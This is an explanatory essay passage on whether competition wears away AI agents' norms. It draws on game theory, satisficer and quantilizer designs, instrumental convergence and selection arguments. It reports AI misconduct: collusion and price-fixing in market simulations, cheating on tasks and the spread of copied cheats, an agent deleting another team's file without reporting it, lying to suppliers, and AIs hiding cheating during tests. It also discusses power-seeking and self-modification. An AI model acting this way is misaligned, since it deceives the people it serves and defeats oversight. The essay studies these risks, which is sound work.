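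With Axelrod's payoffs, a player who always cooperates against tit for tat earns 3 points a round, while one who always cheats earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. If each round has a 10% chance of being the last, cooperating earns 30 points on average and cheating earns 14. If the chance is 75%, cooperating earns 4 on average and cheating earns 5.3.

Google's Gemini models adapted to the conditions and exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even where this was disastrous for them, and Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to forgive. A fixed habit of cooperating can hurt an agent when it is unlikely to meet the same partner again. Most of the models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, were older than the 2025 paper, and a company can change this behavior in its next model. The results are therefore better evidence about the strategies than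 about the companies.

Enforcement can also change the payoffs. In *Institutional AI*, Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) had models compete in a market like the duopoly described earlier. They tested the models with no rules against collusion, with a written prohibition in the models' instructions, and with a system that monitored the market and imposed penalties from a published list. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no rules. Penalties reduced this to 5.6%, but the written prohibition made no reliable difference.

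In the duopoly, two firms that both hold back output earn 12.5% more than two profit maximizers. If an inspector catches half of all collusion, a fine of more than 25% of the ordinary profit makes collusion unprofitable on average. Vending-Bench doesn't deduct such fines from its score, so its results apply only where enforcement is weak or absent, and don't show what a company that regulators might prosecute would earn from a cartel.

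Penalties may be less effective if agents copy cheating even when it is unprofitable. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 AI agents using six leading models. The agents worked on tasks with automated checks and could see their teammates' submissions. In the first round, before there was anything to copy, 33% of agents cheated when told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Cheating rose to 94% among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

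Most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected". When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The imitators in Vega-Redondo's model copy whatever earned the most, but these agents often copied something that had visibly failed. Cheating could therefore spread from a few examples through a company's agents even if it earned the company nothing.

### Do the most capable models cheat more?

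If breaking rules were the easiest way to succeed, we might expect the most capable models to cheat most. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one example, a model asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

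The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same tests.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
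| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, notes that these two models lead the capability index of the research group Epoch AI. Both are among the seven models that cheated least, while open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot are among those that cheated most. So a model can reach the top in capability without cheating often. The strongest models may cheat less because the companies that make them spend the most on training against cheating. Strong models may also cheat less because they can complete more of the tasks honestly.

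Measured cheating rates depend heavily on the test. On peralice's benchmark, which was still in development, Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10%, far more than in Gray Swan's scenarios. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations and treats the counts as minimums because the monitor can miss cases.

A model that rarely cheats on tasks may also trade dishonestly. Opus 5.5 cheated in only 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs but invented quotes and refused refunds in Vending-Bench. Grok 4.7 cheated about twelve times as often in Gray Swan's tests and earned 14% more than Opus 5.5 from its vending machine. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and earned 37% more than Grok, so the amount of misconduct is a poor predictor of earnings even among models that break the rules.

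## Is an AI that stops at "good enough" exploitable, unstable or uncompetitive?

The vending-machine agents had instructions to earn as much as they could. A developer could instead give an AI a modest aim, such as earning $600 a month, and let it stop there. AI safety researchers have discussed such designs for years, because an AI that can stop at a set target has less reason to harm people to get more. Critics object that other traders could drain such an AI's money, that it might turn itself into a maximizer, and that it would lose business to AIs that try to earn as much as possible.

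### Money pumps

Suppose the shopkeeper owns a wool coat. She prefers wool to down, down to leather, and leather to wool. A trader offers her a leather coat in exchange for her wool coat and $1, and she accepts. For another dollar she swaps the leather coat for a down one, and for a third dollar she swaps that for her old wool coat. She is now $3 poorer with the same coat, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

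Philosophers call this a money pump. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the victim has to know in advance what choices she will face. Otherwise her loss might be due to poor information rather than a flaw in her preferences.

In 2007 and 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this idea to AI. He argued that an agent is open to such losses unless it is an expected-utility maximizer, which means it acts as if it scored every outcome and chose the act with the highest average score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, has argued similarly. If they are right, capable AIs will tend to be expected-utility maximizers, because any other kind would keep losing things it wants.

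But an expected-utility maximizer need not always want more. A shopkeeper who cares only about making $600 fits the theory, with a utility of 1 for any winter in which she makes at least that much and 0 for any other. If she has made $1,000, a trader could talk her out of up to $400. She would lose nothing she cares about, but a competitor who kept the $400 and reinvested it would grow faster.

### Preferences with gaps

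The best-known result behind these arguments is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. An agent acts like an expected-utility maximizer if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
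- **Independence:** If it prefers X to Y, it still does when the same chance of Z replaces part of each.
- **Continuity:** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that this theorem has nothing to do with losing money. He went through the other theorems that AI researchers cite and found that they also don't prove what people use them to support. Some concern only an agent's beliefs, and one assumes completeness and transitivity from the start. Omohundro's argument overlooked completeness.

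Norm-bound agents can violate continuity. A shopkeeper does so if no sum of money would persuade her to accept even a tiny increase in her chance of lying. Her norm costs her money, but nobody can lead her through a series of trades that leaves her where she started with less money, as long as her ranking contains no cycle.

Completeness fails when an agent has a gap in its preferences, which is different from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever one you add a dollar to. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if you add a dollar to the egg.

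Such gaps seem to allow another money pump. Suppose the shopkeeper has no preference between the album and $1,000, or between the album and $900. A trader offers to sell her the album for $1,000, then offers to buy it back for $900. She may accept both offers, which would leave her with $900 when she could have kept $1,000.

To prevent this, Thornley proposes a rule that an agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. She has already given up $1,000, so she refuses the $900 and keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred $900 to the album. Thornley shows that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices.

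Critics reply that an agent with this rule behaves much as if its preferences were complete. Once the shopkeeper has swapped $1,000 for the album, she acts as if the album were worth more than $900 to her. An outside observer may take her for an expected-utility maximizer who settles her values as she makes each choice.

The choice of rule also matters. A shopkeeper who swapped only for things she strictly preferred would avoid being exploited by the first trader, but she could miss a profit elsewhere. Suppose she can swap $900 for the album, then the album for $1,000. She would refuse the first swap and miss the extra $100. An agent with gaps therefore has to plan more carefully than one without them, but it doesn't have to lose money.

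AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarizes a broader objection from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Any history of behavior maximizes some utility function, because we can always invent one that ranks that exact history first. For example, an AI that stops at $600 maximizes a function that ranks stopping at $600 first. So requiring an AI to maximize some utility function doesn't rule out any behavior.

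Grace (2021) disagrees in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that the pressure to be coherent still pushes an AI toward consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. Even if she is right, earning exactly $600 a month can be a favored outcome. This pressure would make an AI pursue its aim more consistently, which is different from giving it an unlimited aim.

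### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

An AI that nobody can exploit might still change itself. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a satisficer that makes paperclips and can rewrite its own program. Its goal is met once the expected number of paperclips reaches nine, for example when it assigns a 90% probability to having made ten.

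A maximizer would make at least as many paperclips on average as a satisficer, since it would never pass up a better decision. The satisficer could therefore reach its target by turning itself into a maximizer, and its decision rule allows this because any option that meets the target is acceptable. For a program that can easily edit itself, this may be simpler than working out a complicated plan.

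In an example from the comments on Armstrong's post, a satisficer named Sally can reach her target of nine paperclips only by rewriting herself as a maximizer. She enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine and average 8.5, which is below her target. She would average nine if she held out for ten, as a maximizer would, so she rewrites herself before the toss.

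Sally could avoid this by choosing a whole plan in advance, such as "if I win, refuse the first prize", and sticking to it. She wouldn't need to rewrite herself, but in this game she would do exactly what a maximizer does.

The argument also depends on whether the target applies to the average number of paperclips or to the number actually produced. A gamble with a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips produces ten on average, so Armstrong's satisficer would accept it. But the gamble is worth almost nothing to an AI that counts paperclips only up to nine and maximizes the average of that capped number. This AI would rather have nine paperclips for certain, so it has no use for a maximizer that would take the gamble.

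Armstrong regards the second AI as already a maximizer, with a limited utility function. It might also go to extremes to be sure of its paperclip count. If it is 99.9% sure that it has nine, counting again could make it 99.99% sure, so it would have a reason to keep counting.

The table shows how the argument affects different designs.

| Design | What happens |
|---|---|
| Its average must reach a target, and it can rewrite itself | It may become a maximizer |
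| The same, but it cannot rewrite itself | It may build a separate maximizer |
| It counts output only up to a limit | It gains nothing from unlimited output but may keep seeking certainty |
| It wants an amount within a range, such as 8 to 11 | It avoids becoming a maximizer, which would make too many |
| It must keep its expected output above the target forever | It may switch itself off, so that no bad news can lower its estimate |

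Norms can have the same weakness. One commenter compares Armstrong's satisficer to a man who wants as much money as possible and obeys the law, but can exempt himself from the law whenever he likes. We would expect him to do so. Someone who wants to be honest has no such reason to stop being honest. A limit is therefore more stable if it is part of what the agent wants than if it restricts an agent that wants something else.

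### Do passive tools lose to agents?

A stable AI with modest aims could still fail commercially. The writer Gwern Branwen makes a related argument about tool AIs and agent AIs in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI gives people information and leaves them to act on it, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route. An agent AI takes actions itself. Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools because they are more useful and better at learning.

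Part of Branwen's argument is about speed. Suppose an AI takes five seconds to make a decision and a person takes another five to approve it. Even an infinitely fast AI would only double the number of decisions, but without the person, the number could keep rising as the AI got faster. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess tournaments that allowed computer help, human players once improved the results by choosing among the computer's suggested moves. By about 2007, Branwen says, games were increasingly decided by the humans' mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

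Agents can also learn more efficiently, because they can choose what data to collect and how long to think about each problem. A shopkeeper who chooses which window display to try next will find a good display sooner than a shopkeeper who can only learn from other people's displays.

Branwen adds that an agent can always act like a tool by only giving advice, so it should never do worse than a tool if it has enough data to learn when to hold back. Heiner's shopkeeper lacked that data, and she did better without the option of cutting prices early. Branwen also accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents.

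In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong gives another reason to doubt that tools will remain tools. He suggests that an AI asked for the best plan may recommend that its owner use it as an agent, because it is one of the owner's most powerful resources.

These arguments concern how much freedom an AI has to act, and they don't show that it must always want more. An AI that orders stock, sets prices and stops looking for extra profit once it makes $600 a month is an agent in Branwen's sense, and so is one that refuses to lie to suppliers. If Branwen is right, we should expect businesses to use autonomous AIs, but those AIs could still have modest aims or moral limits.

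Some restraint also seems possible with little loss of helpfulness. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested AI agents that could quit a task when it looked risky or unclear. Most had a strong tendency to carry on by default, but when explicitly instructed to quit in such cases, the agents behaved much more safely and were almost as helpful. The study didn't measure earnings, so we can't infer from it what quitting would cost a business.

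### When pushing harder makes things worse

An AI that optimizes harder helps its owner only if it is optimizing for something the owner wants. In one well-known case, an AI trained to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners found that it could score by circling in one spot and hitting the same boost repeatedly, so it never finished the race.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this problem in language models. They treated the ratings of one large AI model as the truth and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. They then optimized a language model's answers to please the imitators. The imitators' ratings kept rising, but the true rating rose at first and then fell. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one with the highest imitated rating, the true gain roughly followed the formula

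true gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the chosen answers differ from the model's usual ones, α is the initial benefit of choosing, and β is how fast the errors build up. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and disappears when d reaches 10. For any values of α and β, pushing twice as far as the best point wipes out the whole gain. This is worse than the optimizer's curse with equally reliable estimates, where the chosen option disappoints but is still no worse than the others.

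Newer systems have the same problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote an AI agent's instructions to raise the agent's score from an AI judge. The agent was supposed to flag contracts with missing tax clauses. Because of a faulty label, the judge marked one of the agent's correct warnings as a mistake, so the program deleted the tax rules from the instructions. This raised the agent's score but made its work worse. In a single test, the faulty label would have spoiled only one score.

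A company that notices over-optimization can repair the judge, so not every optimizer will fail because of it. The company that optimizes hardest for a proxy may also beat its competitors if customers pay for the proxy itself, as drivers did when they wanted a pass on an emissions test.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a design meant to limit how hard an AI optimizes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. The designer needs a trusted distribution of actions, such as the decisions that experienced shop managers would make, each with its usual probability. The AI ranks these actions by how well it expects them to turn out and picks one at random from the top fraction q (for example, the best 1%).

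Restricting the choice to a fraction q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. The expected harm from using the AI, including harm nobody thought to measure, is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm from the trusted distribution. If the managers would cause some disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with a q of 1% would cause it at most one time in 10,000.

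How much performance a quantilizer gives up depends on the actions available. Suppose the window displays earn between $0 and $1,000 a week, with every amount equally likely. A display chosen at random earns $500 on average, one chosen at random from the top 10% earns $950, and one chosen at random from the top 1% earns $995, only $5 less than the best display. But if one plan in 10,000 would earn $1 million, an optimizer that could recognize that plan would always choose it, while a quantilizer with a q of 1% would choose it only one time in 100.

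Quantilizers are therefore at the greatest disadvantage when success depends on finding a rare, brilliant plan. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects both quantilizers and satisficers to perform significantly worse, because they limit an AI's planning everywhere and not only where it is dangerous. The paper doesn't expect them to be worth that loss.

Choosing a smaller q can also backfire. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends Taylor's guarantee, which applies when the unmeasured effects of an action can be harmful but never beneficial. If the trusted actions cause average unmeasured harm of k, then

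true value ≥ measured value − k/q

Suppose the managers' decisions earn $100 on average and cause $2 of unmeasured harm.

| Actions chosen from | Measured earnings | Greatest expected harm | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the managers' decisions | $100 | $2 | $98 |
| The top 10% | $130 | $20 | $110 |
| The top 1% | $150 | $200 | −$50 |

With these numbers, moderate selection gives a better guarantee than copying the managers, but strong selection gives a much worse one. If unmeasured effects can be good or bad without limit, only copying them gives any guarantee.

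Carey also compared the methods in three computer games with misleading scores. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but scored points for its distance to the right, so the optimizer drove it up a hill on the right and stayed there. The optimizers got high scores but poor true results in all three games. The quantilizers did better than the optimizers every time, but they clearly beat simple imitation in only one game and did slightly worse in the other two. These tests are stronger evidence against maximizing a bad proxy than for using quantilizers.

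Repeated choices are a further problem. Suppose a disaster requires three particular decisions in a row, and the managers make each one 1% of the time. They would cause the disaster one time in a million. But if those three decisions rank highest, an AI that picks from the top 1% each time will make all three and cause the disaster every time. To keep the risk to one in 10,000, it would have to choose all three together as a single plan, which is much harder to do for a whole year of trading.

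Quantilizers can avoid the problem Armstrong describes. Building a maximizer may be a good way to reach a target, but a quantilizer is unlikely to build one if the trusted managers almost never would.

### Can AI systems keep to a target?

A developer who wants an AI with a modest aim also has to get the AI to follow it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models on long tasks described in simple text. In some, the model had to keep a quantity near a target, as a thermostat does, and too much was as bad as too little. In others, it had to harvest a resource without exhausting it, or balance several goals that each had diminishing returns.

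The models sometimes switched to pursuing a single goal without limit, and they usually didn't recover. Newer models may do better, but the results show that an AI can understand a limited aim at the start of a task and still act like a maximizer later.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes another method, in which a language model optimizes one main objective while its answers meet minimum standards on others. The paper leaves open whether this prevents over-optimization.

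Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether limiting the reward itself prevents an AI from gaming it. The agents played a game in which they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They earned a reward for finishing, plus a smaller one for satisfying three artificial needs, such as the need to see new places. Each need started at 0.5, so the agents' total drive, the sum of the squared needs, started at 0.75. At each step, they earned a reward for any fall in this drive. They couldn't earn more than 0.75 this way, however they behaved.

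Metoyer then added a button that set all the needs to zero. Without the button, the agents learned to finish the game in 71 of 80 training runs. With it, they learned to finish in only 2 of 80, and otherwise behaved almost at random.

In every layout Metoyer checked, the strategy that earned the most reward was to press the button once or twice on the way to finishing. The limited reward therefore gave the agents the right incentive, but a standard learning method failed to find this strategy. Adding a penalty of 0.1 for each press fixed the problem in every run. Limiting what an AI can gain from a shortcut may not be enough if the shortcut carries no penalty.

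### Is power useful for almost any goal?

Even an AI with a modest aim might gather resources and resist being switched off, because money and survival help with nearly any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. If it holds strongly enough, an AI with a goal of just $600 a month could behave much like a maximizer.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders of instrumental convergence haven't shown that many agents will pursue enough power to disempower humanity. He separates this from the weaker claims that power would help agents with many different goals and that many agents will therefore pursue it. Thorstad accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

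He also criticizes a mathematical argument that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, an AI can either shut down or enter a room where it can choose among three final states. If each of the four possible endings is equally likely to be the one it values most, shutting down is best for only a quarter of possible goals, so the AI will usually avoid it. In another 2021 piece, Turner argued that similar reasoning applies to satisficers.

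In reply, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of many harmless states in which the AI does things like count sheep. With ten such states, the same counting implies that the AI will choose Dreamland for 10 out of 13 possible goals. If that seems absurd because the AI would value all the Dreamland states about equally, we should also doubt the original count, since training doesn't assign values to outcomes at random.

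This undermines a leading argument for power-seeking, but it doesn't show that AIs won't seek power. One piece of Thorstad's evidence that language models have better values is that GPT-4o refused when he asked it to give people tumors in order to cure cancer faster. A model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it will do. In Andon Labs' business simulations, Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and later considered proposing it anyway.

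For an AI with a modest aim, the usefulness of more resources also depends on how certain it wants to be of achieving that aim. The chain of coat shops that pays out the same amount every year has a 44% chance of lasting forever. By Dutta and Radner's formula, every additional $693,000 in reserve halves its chance of ever going bankrupt. An AI running the chain that wanted the yearly payments to be as certain as possible would never have enough money. If a 90% chance were good enough, it could stop at a reserve of about $2.3 million.

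## Would long competition among AIs wear away their norms?

A developer who builds an AI with stable norms controls only that AI. Other developers will build different ones, businesses will copy whichever serve them best, and newer AIs will replace them all. If AIs with fewer norms spread slightly faster in each round of copying and replacement, norms could become rare even though nobody decided to remove them. The same worry applies to firms in the models of market selection, but AIs can multiply much faster than firms.

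### The argument from natural selection

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways competition could eliminate what people value while technology keeps advancing. Both involve human minds that run as computer programs and can copy themselves. In one scenario, minds save effort by hiring specialized programs to calculate, talk and eventually decide for them. Minds that insist on doing these things themselves fall behind, until there is great wealth but perhaps nobody conscious to enjoy it. In the other, the workers are still conscious but do nothing except work, because those who make time for music or friendship are outcompeted. Bostrom argues that past progress is a poor reason to rule out either outcome, but he doesn't predict that either will happen.

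Other writers have since applied this reasoning to AI systems, using three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. For norms, the argument has four premises:

- **Variation:** AIs differ in how strictly they keep to norms.
- **Inheritance:** New AIs resemble the ones that developers copy or build on.
- **Differential success:** AIs with weaker norms leave more copies and successors.
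- **Persistence:** Nothing cancels this advantage before it has its effect.

If all four are true, norm-bound AIs will make up a shrinking share of all AIs. The main argument for differential success is that norms remove options. An AI that only has to avoid getting caught can do everything a law-abiding AI can do, and can also break the law when that helps it.

Even a small advantage compounds over generations. Suppose 1% of AIs have no norms, and they leave 1% more copies per generation than the rest. After about 920 generations, they would make up 99% of the population. That would take 77 years if a generation lasts a month, or two and a half years if it lasts a day.

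### How well do the premises hold?

AIs vary, as the wide range of cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests showed. Developers can copy a program exactly, so AIs don't have to mutate as animals do, but exact copying also preserves any AIs that lacked norms to begin with. Bostrom points out that new behavior can also come from learning, or from combining parts of different minds. Preventing all such change might require a society that never experiments, which he thinks would be undesirable in itself.

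New AI models seem to inherit norms less reliably than abilities. They keep most of the old abilities because they reuse earlier data and designs, but a developer can add norms in a new version or lose them by accident. For example, Claude Opus 5 joined cartels, but Opus 5.5 rejected them.

Retraining can therefore counteract selection. In the example above, developers cancel the 1% advantage of AIs without norms if they successfully retrain 1% of those AIs in each generation. If they retrain only 0.5%, AIs without norms spread at first but level off at about half the population. This assumes that no AI loses its norms in the meantime and that developers can tell which AIs need retraining.

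Differential success is the most doubtful premise. In the tests described earlier, misconduct predicted earnings poorly, and some of the most capable models rarely cheated. However, developers can remove only the misconduct they find. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AIs cheat, and 50 of these behave well during tests. Testing would remove the other 50, and the remaining cheats would all be good at hiding it. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests this way, using software that recognized a test and reduced emissions only while it lasted.

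An AI can also spread without cheating. If a company has built its operations around one AI and can easily switch off another, it will probably keep the first, regardless of which has better norms.

### Do developers' choices count as natural selection?

Developers choose which AIs to build and copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to mate. A breeder can favor gentle dogs even if fierce ones would do better in the wild, and a developer can favor honest AIs. Those who make the evolutionary argument reply that developers have little choice. If honest AIs earn less, a developer who insists on them will lose customers to one who doesn't, so competition still determines which AIs get copied.

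Whether competition wears away an AI's norms depends partly on how much freedom its developer has. A developer with many close competitors and impatient investors may have almost none. But a leading developer could afford norms that reduce its profits, like the highly productive firms in Dutta and Radner's model. Customers also influence which AIs succeed, and most don't want an AI that deceives them.

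According to some versions of the argument, AIs will become "selfish", meaning that they will behave in ways that spread them at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. By that definition, a bookkeeping program that replaces a clerk is selfish even if it never lies. Competition may well favor such programs, but that doesn't show that it favors AIs that break norms.

### Copying the winning strategy

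A common reply to the pessimists is that an agent can compete as hard as anyone now and pursue its own values later. The idea resembles strategy stealing, a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that same strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

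In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers a world where people control 99% of resources and AIs with different aims control the other 1%. He cites an argument by Jessica Taylor, who also proposed the quantilizer. If people form 99 groups with 1% each, and each group gains influence as effectively as the AIs do, by symmetry each should end up with as much as the AIs. People would therefore keep 99% of the influence on average.

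Suppose the owner of a chain of shops worth $1 million wants to give to charity, and the chain earns 10% a year. If she reinvests everything for 30 years, she can then give away $17.4 million. Until then, her chain grows as fast as one whose owner only wants more shops.

Even on the largest scale, a civilization may lose very little ground if it puts off pursuing its goals until it has finished spreading. Suppose one civilization wants to fill the galaxies with happy lives and another wants only to spread, and both send out spacecraft that build copies of themselves. The first civilization's spacecraft also have to carry instructions for what to do at the end, but these are a tiny part of the load. If they slowed the spacecraft by one part in a trillion, the first civilization would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years. The lag can't grow much larger, because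 distant galaxies are moving away too fast for anyone to reach. In an endless universe without that limit, it would eventually matter.

This reply is much stronger for unusual aims than for norms. The chain's owner can put off her donations, but if she lies to suppliers for 30 years and plans to stop afterward, she isn't bound by a norm of honesty.

### When an agent can't copy the winner

An agent whose norms forbid the winning strategy has to use a different one. If the difference lowers its growth rate even slightly, its share will keep shrinking for as long as the competition lasts.

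Some aims also can't be postponed. If the chain's owner wants to feed people who are hungry today, she has to spend money while her rivals reinvest theirs. If she gave away a tenth of her wealth at the end of each year, she would donate $2.9 million over 30 years, but her chain would shrink to about $740,000. An AI that protects people is at a similar disadvantage, because it has to leave them clean air and farmland that a rival could use for factories.

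Rivals can also coerce an agent by threatening what it cares about. An AI that values human life might give up resources to save hostages, while one that wants only paperclips would ignore the threat. A known policy of never giving in could discourage such threats, just as people who refuse unfair offers tend to get better ones. But the policy would sometimes require the AI to let hostages die, which its norms might not allow.

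Agents that want their successors to share their values face another disadvantage. Suppose each upgrade makes an AI 10% more powerful but has a 5% chance of changing its values. A reckless AI upgrades every month. A careful one spends an extra month checking each upgrade, which removes the risk but means it upgrades only every two months. After a year, the careful AI has 1.8 times its original power and the reckless one has 3.1 times. But the reckless AI has only a 54% chance of still having its original values. Multiplying its power by that chance gives 1.7, slightly less than the careful AI's 1.8, so an AI that cares only about its present values should be careful. The reckless AI still ends up with more power whether or not its values have changed, and an AI that doesn't mind what its successors want has no reason to slow down.

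### Rivals that only want to grow

Competition can leave everyone worse off, as when two countries build weapons that neither wants to pay for. Both would gain from an agreement to build fewer, so better ways of making agreements and checking that they are kept might solve the problem.

Agreements don't help against a rival that values waste for its own sake. Suppose an AI wants only to expand and use up resources as fast as possible, which researchers sometimes call being a locust. It might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips wouldn't do this, because it would need the galaxy to make them. A locust that cared how much territory it held might give up some speed for more territory, but one that valued the burning itself would gain nothing from a deal.

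The locust is a deliberately extreme case. For almost any set of values, we can invent a rival with an advantage over it, but that doesn't mean anybody will build that rival. Still, competition might push ordinary agents partway toward becoming locusts if the agents that start to value growth for its own sake spend less on everything else.

How much a locust could take depends partly on whether defense is easier than attack. Some people think defense would be easier in space, because an attacker has to send its forces across enormous distances, while an owner can defend a star system with fairly few resources. One estimate puts the chance of this at 80%, which implies that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. This assumes that locusts take everything if attack is easier and nothing if defense is, and the 80% is a guess. But the most efficient structures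 in space may be huge and unable to dodge, in which case defending them would take a lot of resources.

When defense is easy, locusts can also keep whatever they reach first. Suppose a locust and a peaceful AI start at opposite ends of a row of stars and spread toward each other. If the locust is 1% faster, it gets just over half of the stars. If they instead start side by side and spread in the same direction, the locust reaches every star first and keeps them all.

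### When competition produces cooperation

In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that the pessimists misunderstand what competition does. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. An organism has limited energy, so it can't be the best at everything. When one species becomes common, others gain by specializing against it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

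Human values came from competition too, Millidge says. Groups whose members helped one another could defeat people who fought alone. Friendship makes such help possible, and anger makes people punish those who take advantage of it. Cultures then turned these feelings into general ideas such as justice and duty. He expects values like these to emerge among AIs under six conditions:

- Many agents have roughly equal power.
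- They can gain by working together.
- Cheating is possible, and agents need ways to prevent it.
- They remember how others behaved.
- They can communicate well.
- They don't have enough computing power to calculate the best response to every situation.

Equal power still allows one AI to be ahead of the others. Millidge distinguishes being "more powerful than anybody" from being more powerful than everybody combined. An AI with 30% of all resources is three times as strong as each of seven rivals with 10%, but the seven can still stop it if they act together.

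Millidge isn't sure that AIs will meet the other conditions. They might read each other's internal workings so well that cheating becomes impossible, or merge instead of trading. With enough computing power, an AI might also work out exactly when to cheat, instead of following simple rules such as "don't steal" as people do. Norms would then be heuristics that a good enough optimizer could do without.

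But besides saving computation, norms can work as commitments, as they did for the shopkeeper and her tailor. If AIs can inspect each other, a norm-bound AI could prove that it will keep its word, and it might then gain more from its norms than it loses by following them. Bostrom similarly suggests that advanced minds might permanently bind themselves to an alliance in a way that others can verify.

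Cooperation among AIs may still be bad for people. The models that fixed prices in Vending-Bench were cooperating with one another at their customers' expense. People cooperate with those who can help or punish them, and very capable AIs might eventually find that humans can do neither. Natural selection produced friendship, but it also produced male lions that kill cubs fathered by other males. Millidge's argument is therefore a good reason to expect AIs to develop some norms, but a weaker reason to expect those norms to protect people.

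### How law changes what competition rewards

Bostrom stresses that laws and institutions, as well as nature, affect what each agent can gain and therefore which agents do best. If efficient but mindless programs threatened to displace conscious beings, a government could ban the programs. But he thinks taxing them and subsidizing the conscious beings would usually be better, since society could still use the programs where they are most productive.

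He gives three reasons not to leave the matter to the market. Powerful competitors might steal what others own, or get governments to pass laws in their favor. People who start out caring about more than growth might change their values over time. And even if everyone wants a world with such people, each person may leave the expense of preserving it to others.

A law could also require developers to build only law-following AIs, which refuse to break the law even when their owners order them to. A business that wanted to commit fraud could then no longer get an advantage by choosing a more obedient model. The requirement would protect only norms that are also laws, so an AI could still tell any lie that the law allows.

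Businesses with lawless AIs can gain market share if regulators close too few of them. Suppose law-abiding businesses grow by 10% a year and lawless ones by 12%. If regulators find and close 5% of the lawless businesses each year, the lawless group grows by only 6.4%, and its market share falls. If they close just 1%, the group grows by 10.9%, and its share rises. The break-even closure rate is about 1.8% a year, so enforcement can work even if it misses most offenders in any one year. But if AIs made it possible to grow by 20% through crime, regulators would have to close more than 8% a year.

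Regulators also can't close a business in another country. Bostrom argues that a country that gives up productivity to protect its values will lose ground to countries that don't. He thinks only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could prevent this. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforce.

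This conclusion assumes that norms put the countries that follow them at a disadvantage. If honest AIs make contracts easier to trust, a country that requires honesty could grow faster than its rivals and would not need a world government to protect it. A country could also refuse to buy from businesses that use lawless AIs, though its inspectors would need to know how those AIs behaved abroad. Bostrom's argument is most convincing for norms that slow a country down and for contests such as war, where refusing to trade is not enough. A government that expects to lose a war without autonomous weapons may accept a 10% risk of losing control of them.

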